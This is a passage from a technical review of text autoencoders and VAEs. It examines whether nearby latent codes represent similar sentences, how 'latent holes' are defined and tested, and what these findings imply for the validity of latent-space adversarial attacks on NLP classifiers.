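| Similar sentences have neighbouring codes | 0.65 nats | 0.70 nats |
| Dissimilar sentences have neighbouring codes | 0.65 nats | 1.34 nats |

Denoising therefore favours the orderly arrangement by 0.64 nats. In general, the theorem covers cases where the distance δ within a close pair satisfies

δ < (ln 2 + 2 ln σ(Lζ)) / L

where ζ is the distance between pairs and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). In the example this limit is 0.68.

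The noiseless case also shows why a Lipschitz decoder gives little protection against an attack. If the decoder always outputs the most likely sentence, it reconstructs all four sentences perfectly, even though none has a probability much above one half. A step of 0.1 can then change the output from the sentence about the film to the one about the soup.

### From four sentences to clusters

Theorem 3 extends the argument to n sentences in clusters of K, with noise that replaces each sentence with a random member of its own cluster. Written as a loss, the result is:

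denoising loss ≥ ln K + (1/n²) × sum of −ln σ(L × distance between codes)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of sentences from different clusters. The first term, ln K, is unavoidable and comes from not knowing which member of the cluster was the original. The second term is larger when sentences from different clusters have nearby codes. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if its codes coincide and 0.007 if L times the distance between them is 5.

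This is a lower bound on the loss for each arrangement, and a model's actual loss may be higher. It shows that mixing the clusters raises the minimum possible loss, but not that keeping them apart achieves the minimum. In the four-sentence example, the bound is 0.70 nats for the orderly arrangement, very close to the actual loss, and 0.86 nats for the disorderly one, where the actual loss is 1.34.

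### Five clusters of binary sequences

Real encoders have limits, so Shen and colleagues checked whether the problem occurs in trained networks. They generated five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, and made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. Two variants of the same sequence differ in 16 positions on average, and two variants of different sequences differ in about 25.

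They then trained an adversarial autoencoder with two-dimensional codes, which they could plot directly. It met its training objectives, since it reconstructed all 500 sequences perfectly and the critic could not distinguish their codes from samples of the prior. But the plot showed the five clusters mixed together.

The denoising version had the same architecture, but the encoder received sequences with some digits flipped at random. This version also reconstructed every intact sequence perfectly, and its codes for different clusters were separate. Flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the digits gave similar results, as did repeating the comparison with five-dimensional codes.

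### Neighbours among Yelp reviews

For the main test, Shen and colleagues used single sentences from Yelp reviews, 444,000 for training and 127,000 for testing. The denoising model deleted each word with probability 0.3 during training. For each test sentence, they found the 10 nearest sentences by normalised edit distance, which is the number of word edits divided by the length of the longer sentence. Recall is the share of these 10 that are also among the k sentences whose codes are nearest by Euclidean distance.

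Denoising gave the highest recall at every k, about 1.5 to 2 times that of the plain adversarial autoencoder. ARAE's recall was below 1%, so low that the graph omits it. A random ordering of 127,000 codes would have a recall of about 0.008% at k = 10, so ARAE may have done better than chance. But its nearest codes almost never belonged to the sentences with the most similar wording.

In the plain model, the five nearest neighbours of "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable" included "my cashier did not smile, barely said hello" and "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable". In the denoising model, all five praised a member of staff, as in "the manager, linda, was very very attentive and personable".

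In the paper's appendix, a recurrent encoder with random weights and no training had good recall. Shen and colleagues suspect that training a plain autoencoder, which has no prior to match, doesn't undo this initial order. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which shows only that the loss does not favour any pairing of sentences with codes. The network's architecture and initial weights can still affect which pairing it learns. The pressure to match a prior may scramble the codes in the adversarial models, but Shen and colleagues do not test this separately.

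### High similarity but poor ranking

The recall result is compatible with the earlier report by Zhao, Kim and colleagues that ARAE gives very similar codes to sentences within five edits of each other, though the two findings seem to conflict. Average cosine similarity measures how close two codes are, while recall depends on whether other codes are closer.

Recall at k = 10 can be near zero even when sentences with similar wording have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If unrelated sentences average 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.3% of them will exceed 0.95. Among 127,000 test sentences, about 2,900 unrelated ones would then have closer codes than a typical rewording.

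This explanation is an inference, and the figures are invented. The average similarity between the codes of unrelated sentences would show whether it is correct, but the published comparison covers only sentences with similar wording. The experiments also used different data (photo captions and restaurant reviews) and separately trained models, which could explain part of the gap.

Low recall weakens the case for using ARAE in attacks, as Zhao, Dua and Singh did in 2017. It tests their method only indirectly, because recall depends on where the encoder places existing sentences, while their search moved noise vectors and depended on what the generator and decoder produced from them.

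### Reconstruction against fluency

An attacker also needs a model that reconstructs well and generates fluent sentences, but these goals conflict. Shen and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation in several models and plotted reconstruction BLEU against forward perplexity. The plain adversarial autoencoder reconstructed almost perfectly, but its random samples were poor English. Lowering the KL weight of a VAE and adding Gaussian noise to the codes of an adversarial autoencoder gave similar trade-offs, and ARAE did no better than either.

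Denoising gave better fluency at every level of reconstruction. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that deleting words forces the encoder to treat neighbouring sentences consistently, whereas noise added to a code has no direct connection with how the encoder processes words. Replacing words instead of deleting them gave a similar trade-off but lower recall, perhaps because replacement cannot turn a sentence into a shorter neighbour.

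### Changing tense and sentiment by arithmetic

If the codes are well organised, moving them in a fixed direction should have a consistent effect. Shen and colleagues computed a "tense vector", the difference between the average code of 100 past-tense sentences and the average code of 100 present-tense sentences. They added it to or subtracted it from the codes of test sentences, decoded the results, and used a parser to check the tense.

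| Model | Tense changed | BLEU against the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 9.7% | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| ARAE | 17.2% | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial autoencoder, noise added to codes | 43.6% | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| VAE, KL weight 0.15 | 49.0% | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Denoising adversarial autoencoder | 50.3% | 54.3 | 32.0 |

The denoising model turned "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" into "i enjoyed hanging out in their hookah lounge". The VAE produced "i made up out in the backyard springs salad".

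Human annotators compared these two models on 200 sentences, 34 of which had no tense that could sensibly be inverted. The denoising model changed the tense and stayed faithful to the original in 45% of the other 166 sentences, and the VAE did so in 31%. Both rates are below half, even though changing the tense often takes only one word.

A "sentiment vector", made in the same way from negative and positive sentences, shows how quickly the rest of the content disappears as the step grows. A classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed:

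| Step | Plain model: sentiment changed | Plain model: BLEU | Denoising model: sentiment changed | Denoising model: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × vector | 7.2% | 86.0 | 36.2% | 40.9 |
| 1.5 × vector | 25.1% | 59.6 | 73.6% | 18.2 |
| 2 × vector | 57.5% | 27.4 | 91.8% | 7.3 |

At the largest step, perplexity was 139.8 for the plain model and 61.8 for the denoising model. The plain model often returned the input unchanged until the step was large enough to garble the sentence. Given "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy", it copied the sentence exactly at the first two steps and returned "the food is entirely and beef" at the third. The denoising model returned "the food is tremendous and fresh" at the first step.

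A better-organised latent space is useful for rewriting reviews but less suitable for attacking a sentiment classifier, because a step of the same size is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with a different correct label.

### Similar wording and opposite meaning

The recall test measures similarity by edit distance, which is a poor substitute for similarity in meaning. "I will come back" and "I will never come back" have opposite meanings but are only one edit apart, a normalised distance of 0.2. "I plan to return soon" means nearly the same as "I will come back" but is four edits away from it, a normalised distance of 0.8. A model with perfect recall on this test would rank the opposite sentence well ahead of the paraphrase.

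Word deletion builds this ranking into the training. With a deletion rate of 0.3, "I will never come back" loses only the word "never" about 7% of the time, and the encoder receives "I will come back". The positive sentence, "I will come back", reaches the encoder unchanged 24% of the time. If both sentences are equally common in the data, and no other sentence matters, the decoder should output the positive sentence for this input 77% of the time and the negative one 23% of the time. Placing the two sentences close together helps the model lower its training loss.

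The sentiment experiment produced an example close to this case. One step along the sentiment vector turned "i really love the authentic food and will come back again" into "i really love the authentic food and will never come back again". This single edit, the insertion of "never", reversed the reviewer's plan to return.

Sentences with similar phrasing can also get nearby codes when their subjects differ. On questions from Yahoo, the denoising model's nearest neighbours for "how many gospels are there that were n't included in the bible ?" included "how many litres of water is there in the sea ?" and "how many times have you been grounded in the last year ?"

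Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right definition of similarity depends on the task, and leave more sophisticated kinds of noise to future work. Their theorems would also apply to noise that replaced each sentence with a paraphrase, which would encourage sentences with similar meanings to have nearby codes. But this requires a supply of reliable paraphrases, which an attacker could use directly without searching a latent space.

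Text VAEs also tend to encode surface features. *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Semantic Variational Autoencoder for Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2018) had argued that the last state of a recurrent encoder is "hardly a semantic space". Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, found that standard models partly memorise a sentence's first word and its length. Their alternative models, some of which ignore word order, recovered these details less accurately, but their codes predicted topic or sentiment better.

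### Comparison with human similarity ratings

A more direct test compares latent distance with people's judgements. Standard datasets for semantic textual similarity contain pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings. Researchers encode both sentences in each pair, compute the cosine similarity of the two codes, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the cosine similarities and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

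In *LlaMaVAE*, Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) ran this test on two VAEs built from pretrained Transformers. The first, Optimus, combines BERT as the encoder with GPT-2 as the decoder. Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) had presented it in *OPTIMUS* as the first large-scale language VAE and credited it with a "smooth latent space structure". The second, Zhang and colleagues' own LlaMaVAE, combines sentence-T5, which produces sentence vectors, with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues trained both VAEs on 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences, with 768-dimensional codes, and did not tune them on the similarity task.

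The table gives correlations for two of the six datasets, STS-B and SICK-R. The baseline averages a fixed vector for each word (GloVe), so it ignores word order.

| Model | KL weight | STS-B | SICK-R | Reconstruction BLEU (0 to 1), Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | 0 | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.65 |
| Optimus | 1 | 0.155 | 0.302 | 0.54 |
| LlaMaVAE | 0 | 0.625 | 0.696 | 0.83 |
| LlaMaVAE | 1 | 0.281 | 0.339 | 0.75 |
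| Average of word vectors | none | 0.580 | 0.538 | none |

With the full KL penalty, both VAEs did much worse than averaged word vectors. On the other four datasets, the word vectors beat both VAEs at either setting. The KL penalty keeps text decoded from points between codes fluent, but it also removed most of the VAEs' agreement with human ratings. Reconstruction quality fell far less. Optimus lost about a sixth of its reconstruction BLEU score but more than two thirds of its correlation with human ratings on STS-B, so an attacker who checks only whether D(E(x)) resembles x could miss the lost agreement.

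Even the better correlations probably overstate how far an attacker can rely on the codes. The datasets range from unrelated sentences to near-paraphrases, and a model can score well by telling these extremes apart. An attacker needs the codes to distinguish a harmless rewording from a small change that reverses the meaning, and an overall correlation doesn't measure this separately.

Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its code. With the full KL penalty, the classifiers identified a word in the sentence with 7.0% accuracy for Optimus and 6.3% for LlaMaVAE, compared with 91.6% for an average of word vectors. They predicted the tense of the main verb with 66.4% accuracy for Optimus and 68.2% for LlaMaVAE. The researchers concluded that the codes hold too little semantic information to represent content in fine detail, and that the decoder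 determines the choice of words instead.

A smoothness score measures how directly the meaning changes along a straight line between two codes. It divides the semantic distance between the two end sentences, estimated from word vectors, by the total distance covered in the steps between them. A perfectly direct path scores 1. The averages for both models, across four datasets and two KL weights, were between 0.12 and 0.23, so the decoded sentences covered four to eight times the direct distance. On one path, moving a tenth of the way changed "Mars contains ice" to "Mars is a planet".

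Similarities between sentence vectors can match human ratings fairly well even when the model was not trained to match them. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a search for vectors that make an unmodified GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence when added to its internal activations. The cosine similarities between these vectors matched the human ratings in STS-B better than those from earlier unsupervised methods of extracting sentence vectors from language models. However, this approach does not use a VAE, and finding each vector requires a separate optimisation instead of one pass through an encoder.

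Newer VAE research has mostly measured properties other than whether similar sentences get nearby codes. In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a software library for joining pretrained encoders and decoders through a latent code. They compared 12 combinations, each with and without labels for semantic roles (who did what to whom), on about 12,500 short science explanations. Reconstruction BLEU ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. The smallest pair, BERT and GPT-2, scored best when given the role labels. Without the labels, Stella, the largest encoder, reconstructed worse than BERT with every decoder. The other scores measure disentanglement, the degree to which separate dimensions hold separate properties of a sentence. Disentanglement can make a code easier to edit, but it doesn't show that nearby codes represent sentences with similar meanings.

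None of these experiments compares latent distance with entailment labels, which would be the most relevant test for the SNLI attacks.

### Isotropy and topic

Another line of work concerns whether codes are isotropic, meaning spread equally in all directions. If they instead crowd into a narrow cone, any two codes have a high cosine similarity, even if their sentences are unrelated. Such crowding would reconcile the two ARAE results.

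Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi (2022), in *On the Effect of Isotropy on VAE Representations of Text*, modified the VAE to encourage isotropy by having its encoder output one standard deviation for all dimensions instead of one for each. The model then has to use either every dimension or none. The codes of encyclopedia entries from DBpedia had isotropy scores of 0.087 for a plain autoencoder, 0.62 for a standard VAE and 0.77 for the modified one, out of a maximum of 1.

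One study tested whether a classifier could predict a text's topic from its code after 30% of the words were deleted. It did not collect similarity ratings. With 14 DBpedia topics, accuracy was 76.4% for the standard VAE, 83.1% for the plain autoencoder and 83.5% for the isotropic VAE. With 10 Yahoo topics, it was 24.1%, 30.7% and 34.0%. The plain autoencoder did nearly as well as the isotropic VAE despite its very low isotropy score, so isotropy alone does not determine how much a code reveals about the topic. *Is anisotropy really the cause of BERT embeddings not being semantic?* (2022) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion about BERT, attributing part of the mismatch between distance and meaning to biases such as word frequency, punctuation and capitalisation, though these did not fully explain it.

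Topic is also much coarser than meaning. "The film was wonderful" and "The film was woeful" have the same topic, so codes could cluster perfectly by topic and still put opposite reviews next to each other.

An earlier version of the isotropy study, *The Neglected Sibling* (2021), includes a test closer to what an attacker needs. Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi trained each VAE towards a fixed KL divergence, given in nats. They encoded and decoded each text without moving its code, then had a separate classifier label the result. The table gives the classifier's score on the decoded texts as a percentage of its score on the originals.

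| Model | DBpedia | Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 92% | 65% |
| Standard VAE, 5 nats | 54% | 24% |
| Isotropic VAE, 5 nats | 47% | 29% |
| Standard VAE, 15 nats | 80% | 36% |
| Isotropic VAE, 15 nats | 84% | 54% |
| Standard VAE, 50 nats | 89% | 51% |
| Isotropic VAE, 50 nats | 93% | 65% |

At 15 nats, decoding through the standard VAE lowered the classifier's score by a fifth on DBpedia and by nearly two thirds on Yahoo. An attack on a topic classifier through such a model would often start from a sentence whose correct topic had already changed.

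## Latent holes and jumps in the decoder's output, 2018–2022

Even if an encoder arranged sentences perfectly by meaning, a small change in the code z could still produce an unrelated sentence. The decoder's word probabilities change gradually with z, but it outputs whole words, so the text can only change abruptly.

Researchers use the term "latent holes" for places in the latent space where short steps cause problems in the decoder's output. They have given the term at least three different meanings, and two of the main studies seem to contradict each other partly for this reason.

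### How a tiny step changes a whole sentence

Suppose a decoder trained on photo captions has written "A" and gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 and "man" 0.49. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, it writes "dog" and continues to "A dog is running through a field". A tiny step in latent space then changes the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51. The decoder now writes "man", and because each later choice depends on the words so far, the caption becomes "A man is playing a guitar". If the decoder sampled its words instead, the share of captions starting with "A dog" would fall only from 51% to 49%.

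Greedy decoding divides latent space into cells, each containing all the codes that decode to one particular sentence. The output changes suddenly at the border between cells. Because sentences are discrete, every text decoder has these borders unless it collapses and gives the same sentence for every code.

A Lipschitz decoder has such borders too. If a word's log-probability can change by at most 1 per unit of latent distance, the step from 0.49 to 0.51 can be as short as ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, reaching a tie would take a step of at least ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3. Confident decoders therefore have larger cells, but one uncertain word is enough to put a border close to the code.

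Images behave differently. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analyses a VAE trained on two equally common images, written as a and −a. Along the line between their codes, the best possible decoder outputs

a × tanh(z / ℓ)

The decoder outputs a blend of the two images inside a narrow band, whose width depends on ℓ, and nearly a pure image on either side. Lowering the KL weight makes the band thinner but never removes it. A greedy text decoder can't output a blend, so it switches from one sentence to the other at a single point.

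How much of the sentence changes after a switch depends on how much the decoder relies on the code. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* has an example of each extreme. When the researchers increased the number of trainable weights in one model, its average loss fell from 0.083 to 0.012. This loss was calculated with the correct preceding words supplied, so it doesn't measure what the model writes after its first mistake. When the model had to continue from its own words, the share of texts it reproduced exactly fell from 30.6% to 0.4%.

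In the other example, the researchers decoded the same code twice with random sampling. One caption had "toward" where the other had "towards", but the remaining 175 words were identical. A code of 256 vectors contains enough information for the decoder to produce almost the same text each time, while the single short vector in most sentence VAEs usually doesn't.

### Holes as jumps

In *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) devised a test for jumps while studying encoders for rotated objects, where jumps can be unavoidable. For example, if a compass direction is encoded as a single number from 0 to 360, the neighbouring directions 359° and 0° have codes at opposite ends of the range.

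The test moves along a path of closely spaced inputs u₁, u₂ and so on, and compares the change in the network's output with the change in its input. For a network g, the ratio at step i is

distance between g(uᵢ₊₁) and g(uᵢ) / distance between uᵢ₊₁ and uᵢ

A path counts as discontinuous if its largest ratio is more than 10 times the 90th percentile of its ratios. Falorsi and colleagues tested 1,000 paths per model. All of them were discontinuous for a plain autoencoder with ordinary three-dimensional codes, and none were for a version whose latent space had the same shape as the set of rotations. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) reports that VAEs and plain autoencoders also generally failed to learn a continuous, reversible encoding of images of rotated objects.

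A text decoder maps codes to sentences or word probabilities. If the outputs are greedily decoded sentences, the ratio is zero inside a cell and grows without limit at a border as the steps get shorter, because the sentences stay equally far apart while the codes get closer. On a fine enough path, nearly all the ratios would be zero, including the 90th percentile, so every word switch would count as a discontinuity. The test would treat a switch from "toward" to "towards" the same as one from "dog" to "man". To separate them, the researcher would need a threshold based on a distance between sentences that reflects their meaning.

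### Holes as empty regions

The second definition concerns where the training sentences are. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, start from the fact that a VAE's decoder trains only on codes drawn from the encoder's distributions q(z | x). The average of these distributions over all N training sentences is called the aggregated posterior:

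q(z) = (1/N) × (q(z | x₁) + q(z | x₂) + … + q(z | x_N))

A code z is in a hole if q(z) is low. Xu and colleagues' latent vacancy hypothesis is that text VAEs have many holes, and that the decoder may fail in them because it was not trained on codes from them.

A Gaussian density is never zero, so this definition needs a cut-off. Xu and colleagues keep the densest region of the latent space that contains a given share of the probability, say 99%. They call the space vacant if this region has gaps or consists of separate pieces.

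They tested the hypothesis on Yelp reviews, using a VAE with an 80-dimensional code, a KL weight of 0.35 and extra encoder updates. One dimension predicted a review's sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others were near 50%. They shifted this dimension by one or two standard deviations, or set it to the most extreme value in the training data. One original sentence was "the pizza is offered without toppings and it 's lacking in flavor". The smallest change produced a sentence about pizza "lacking in pittsburgh sauce", which was still negative. The largest produced "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch", which is positive but no longer about pizza.

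They then computed −log q(z) for the codes of 1,000 test sentences before and after each change. The values rose after the change, more so for larger changes, so the altered codes were in emptier regions. This fits the hypothesis, but larger changes also move a code further from the original sentence, which could damage the content even in a densely filled space.

### The topological test

Xu and colleagues also compared text with images, using an algorithm called mapper. It works as follows:

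1. Draw 100,000 codes from the encoder's distributions for the training data, and keep only 16 dimensions of each.
2. Reduce each code to one number, here the sum of its coordinates, and divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group codes that are close to each other in the 16 dimensions.
4. Draw each group as a dot, and connect two dots if their groups share a code.

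The dots for a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters formed one connected network, apart from small fragments at the finest resolution. For the text VAE, they formed many separate pieces at every resolution.

This is more direct evidence of gaps than the sentiment experiment, but it compares only one text model with one image model. The grouping step also used the same radius for both, so the text model's network could break up without any real gaps if its codes were more spread out.

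### Confining the code to a triangle

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to change the code only within a region that training has filled. They split the code into 16 dimensions for general properties such as sentiment and 64 for everything else. The mean of the first part has to be a weighted average of three learned corner vectors,

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃, where the weights p are positive and add up to 1

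so it always lies inside a triangle. One extra loss term keeps the corners at right angles to each other, with a squared length of α. The squared length of μ is then at least α/3, which stops this part of the code from collapsing. With their setting of α = 100, its KL cost can't fall below 16.7 nats. Another loss term makes each sentence's position match its own encoding better than other sentences' positions do, which spreads the sentences over the triangle.

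To change a review's sentiment, they moved the first part of its code to the positive or negative corner, which they identified from 10 positive and 10 negative sentences. A classifier then judged the sentiment of the decoded sentence:

| Model and change | Sentiment changed | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, one standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| VAE, two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
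| VAE, most extreme value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
| Triangle model | 60.2% | 33.7 |
| Triangle model without the corner term | 10.8% | 33.3 |
| Triangle model without the spreading term | 12.3% | 49.3 |

The triangle model changed the sentiment about as often as the VAE did at two standard deviations, but preserved nearly three times as much of the wording, as measured by BLEU. Its altered codes were also in regions about as dense as those of the original codes, and its mapper network was connected. The last row of the table is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because without the spreading term, most of the triangle stayed empty and moving to a corner usually had no effect on the sentiment. But the triangle model also differs from the VAE in other ways, such as using pretrained word vectors for the first part of the code, so filling the gaps may not explain the whole improvement.

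Filling the gaps did not preserve the content either. A version that used BERT for the first part of the code turned "friendly and welcoming with a fun atmosphere and terrific food" into "the hummus is ridiculously greasy and tasteless". The output is fluent and has the requested sentiment, but it mentions hummus, which the input did not.

### Searching for jumps in text decoders

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, adapted the jump test to text decoders. They measured the change in output with the Wasserstein distance, because ordinary distances between pixel values have no counterpart for sentences. Checking a fine grid in 32 dimensions is impossible, so they searched a small part of the space:

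1. Encode the training sentences and reduce their codes from 32 dimensions to 8, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
2. Choose a box that contains 8 encoded training sentences, and a random point inside it.
3. Follow the lines through this point that run parallel to the box's edges, in steps of one hundredth of the smallest standard deviation the encoder gives any training sentence.
4. Convert each point on these lines back to 32 dimensions, decode it, and compute the ratio of output change to latent distance.
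5. Mark unusually large ratios as holes, and draw new lines through each hole.
6. Stop after finding 200 holes. If a round finds none, start again from another random point.

A ratio is unusually large if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. The search usually found 200 holes in under five minutes, whereas earlier methods often needed half an hour to find one.

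Li and colleagues ran the search 50 times for each combination of five VAEs and four datasets, and found holes in every combination. One VAE was a standard model with KL annealing, and the other four were variants designed to reduce posterior collapse. The datasets were Yelp, Yahoo, SNLI and Wikipedia. In one run on Wikipedia, using three dimensions, the box was about 0.1 wide in a latent space more than 5 wide, and the search found 200 holes along only 85 lines.

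The threshold depends on the other ratios, so it would mark some points as holes even for a smooth decoder. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 1 in 285 would exceed it, or about two on a line of 570 points. The number of holes alone is therefore weak evidence that the output jumps.

The decoded examples are better evidence. For one pair of neighbouring codes, a model trained on SNLI produced "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". Another pair decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman" and "a married couple is resting". Li and colleagues describe such neighbours as completely unrelated in meaning. If the decoder was greedy, such jumps would be expected at the border between two cells.

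### Hole density and text quality

Li and colleagues also found that models with denser holes produced worse text. They measured density by the number of lines needed to find 200 holes, and quality by the perplexity of the sentences decoded from those holes. On Yelp and Wikipedia, the five models' ranking by perplexity was exactly the reverse of their ranking by number of lines. The relationship was weakest on SNLI, where the rank correlation was −0.70. If the two measures were unrelated, five models would show a correlation at least this negative about 12% of the time.

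The results don't show that the holes cause the poor text. The table gives the perplexity of sentences decoded from holes, from the next point on the same line, and from the holes' codes by an untrained decoder. "Sample-based VAE" replaces the encoder's Gaussian distributions with more flexible ones, and it had the sparsest holes of the five.

| Data and model | Hole | Next point | Untrained decoder |
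|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, standard VAE | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yelp, sample-based VAE | 298 | 294 | 18,211 |
| SNLI, standard VAE | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| SNLI, sample-based VAE | 975 | 911 | 40,692 |
| Wikipedia, standard VAE | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |
| Wikipedia, sample-based VAE | 1,090 | 1,039 | 5,320 |

Across all 20 combinations, perplexity was only 1% to 13% lower at the next point than in the hole, although the difference was statistically significant in 18 of them. The differences between models were much larger. A model that produces poor text in holes also produces poor text next to them, so something else about the model probably accounts for most of the correlation.

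The small difference between neighbours also makes sense because the test's ratio is the same in both directions. It therefore locates a jump between two points but can't show that one is inside a hole and the other outside.

### Whether the holes are vacant

Li and colleagues concluded that the latent vacancy hypothesis "does not hold empirically" because sentences decoded from holes were far better than an untrained decoder's output. But a trained decoder is also a language model, so it would produce something better than random words from almost any code. A fairer test would compare the same trained decoder's output for codes from densely filled regions with its output for codes from empty ones.

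The two studies also examined different parts of the latent space. Li and colleagues searched small boxes around encoded training sentences, where the aggregated posterior is likely to be fairly dense, while Xu and colleagues studied codes that had moved into sparse regions. Li and colleagues' results show that jumps are not confined to empty regions, but they provide little evidence about how decoders behave in empty ones. An empty region can contain no jumps at all if it lies inside one large cell where the output never changes.

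Li and colleagues offer a proof that the jump test catches every hole that the density test would catch, but the proof has two flaws. First, it applies the triangle inequality to a squared distance, for which the inequality can fail. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Second, it uses a different formula for density from that of Xu and colleagues, who average the densities of all the training sentences and then take the negative logarithm. Li and colleagues take the negative logarithms first and then average them.

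The order matters. Suppose there are two training sentences with one-dimensional codes at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Code | Logarithm of the average (Xu and colleagues) | Average of the logarithms (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, in the gap between the sentences | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| 3, at one of the sentences | 1.61 | 9.92 |

A higher score means a hole is more likely. Xu and colleagues' formula correctly identifies the gap as a hole, but the other formula identifies a training sentence as the hole. The proof therefore doesn't connect the jump test to the vacancy hypothesis.

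### Holes as a mismatch with the prior

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, use a third definition. They compare the aggregated posterior with the prior p(z), from which a VAE draws codes to generate new text, and define the density gap at a code as

log (q(z) / p(z))

A hole is a region where the two densities differ. The average density gap over codes drawn from q(z) is the mismatch part of the KL term. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the KL term with an estimate of this average, computed separately for each dimension over small batches of texts. The new term penalises the mismatch but not the information in the code.

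The table gives some of their results on Yahoo. A dimension is active if it varies between texts, and consistent if the overall distribution of codes on it matches the prior.

| Model | KL (nats) | Active dimensions (of 32) | Consistent dimensions (of 32) | Log-likelihood under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE with annealing | 0.0 | 0 | 32 | −330.7 |
| Batch normalisation, mild setting | 6.6 | 32 | 32 | −327.6 |
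| Free bits, target of 16 nats | 16.1 | 32 | 8 | −325.7 |
| KL weight of 0.1 | 83.7 | 32 | 0 | −369.9 |
| Density-gap training | 70.8 | 32 | 32 | −358.0 |

By this definition, a collapsed VAE has no holes, since every sentence's distribution equals the prior. Earlier remedies for collapse tended to create holes as they put more information into the code. Density-gap training kept every dimension active and consistent, but its likelihood was 27 nats per text worse than the standard VAE's.

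Consistency in each dimension also doesn't rule out gaps in the space as a whole. If two dimensions always had equal values, all the codes would lie on a diagonal line with gaps on either side. Each dimension could still match the prior perfectly, and the paper's measure would then count both as consistent.

The first row of the table also gives reason to doubt some of the holes found in 2021. Li and colleagues trained their standard VAE on Yahoo with a similar annealing schedule, and the search needed the fewest lines to find 200 holes in it. If that VAE had collapsed as completely as the model in the first row, greedy decoding would have produced the same sentence everywhere, with no jumps to find. Either its code still carried some information, or the search detected something other than the code's effect, such as tiny numerical differences or randomness in decoding.

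Zhang and colleagues also greedily decoded points between the codes of two texts. They scored each result by how many words it shared, in the same order, with the two texts. Scores tended to dip in the middle of the path, and density-gap training did better than the other methods on Yahoo. But the score measures shared wording, so it can't show whether the meaning changed gradually.

### Later tests

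*Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) describes a detector that identifies unusual inputs by checking whether their codes land in holes. The detector worked less well as the researchers lowered the decoder's Lipschitz constant from 10 to 1, which suggests that limiting how fast the output can change reduces this kind of hole. For text, though, this limit could only enlarge the cells without removing their borders.

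The autoencoders in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* appear to have very large cells. The researchers added random noise to every number in the code and compared the decoded text with the text from the unaltered code. For a version built on Qwen2.5, word similarity was 0.999 at a noise level of 1.0, 0.85 at 1.5 and 0.26 at 2.0. The numbers in these codes have a standard deviation of about 1, so noise as large as the codes' own variation left the text almost unchanged, but similarity dropped quickly above that level.

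An attacker who searched for the nearest border could reach it with a far shorter step than random noise does. The code contains 229,376 numbers, so noise with a level of 1.0 has a total length of about 480 but moves the code only about 1 unit in any particular direction.

The researchers also decoded the midpoint between two texts' codes. The decoded text was often coherent and frequently kept the sentence structure of one or both texts while swapping people, actions or causes. They caution that straight paths between codes don't reliably preserve meaning.

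### What holes do to an attack

While an attack's search stays in the original sentence's cell, it sends the target model the same sentence each time. The output can change only once the search crosses into another cell, so the shortest successful step always ends at a border. The latent distance therefore depends on the decoder's confidence in its words as well as on the target model's weaknesses. Discarding repeated sentences avoids wasted queries but doesn't make the distance more meaningful.

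An empty region of the latent space may decode to broken text, such as "a pizza lacking in Pittsburgh sauce". This is a minor problem, because a perplexity limit or a grammar check can remove many such sentences before they reach the target model. The attack loses some candidates and may fail more often, but its remaining results are no less valid.

A jump between two fluent sentences is much harder to detect. Suppose the premise is "An old man is throwing a ball for his dogs" and the hypothesis is "an old man plays with his dogs", which is an entailment. A tiny step in latent space changes the hypothesis to "a crowd smiles at people", and the target model stops predicting entailment. The new prediction is correct, but the search records a successful attack at a very short distance. The new sentence would pass a grammar check and probably a perplexity limit too.

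Checking the density of the code wouldn't reliably help either, because Li and colleagues found jumps close to encoded training sentences. Kalinin notes that even for images, a code with few training examples nearby can be likely under the prior and decode to something a classifier confidently recognises. An attacker would have to compare the meanings of the original and decoded sentences directly, a step that measuring latent distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

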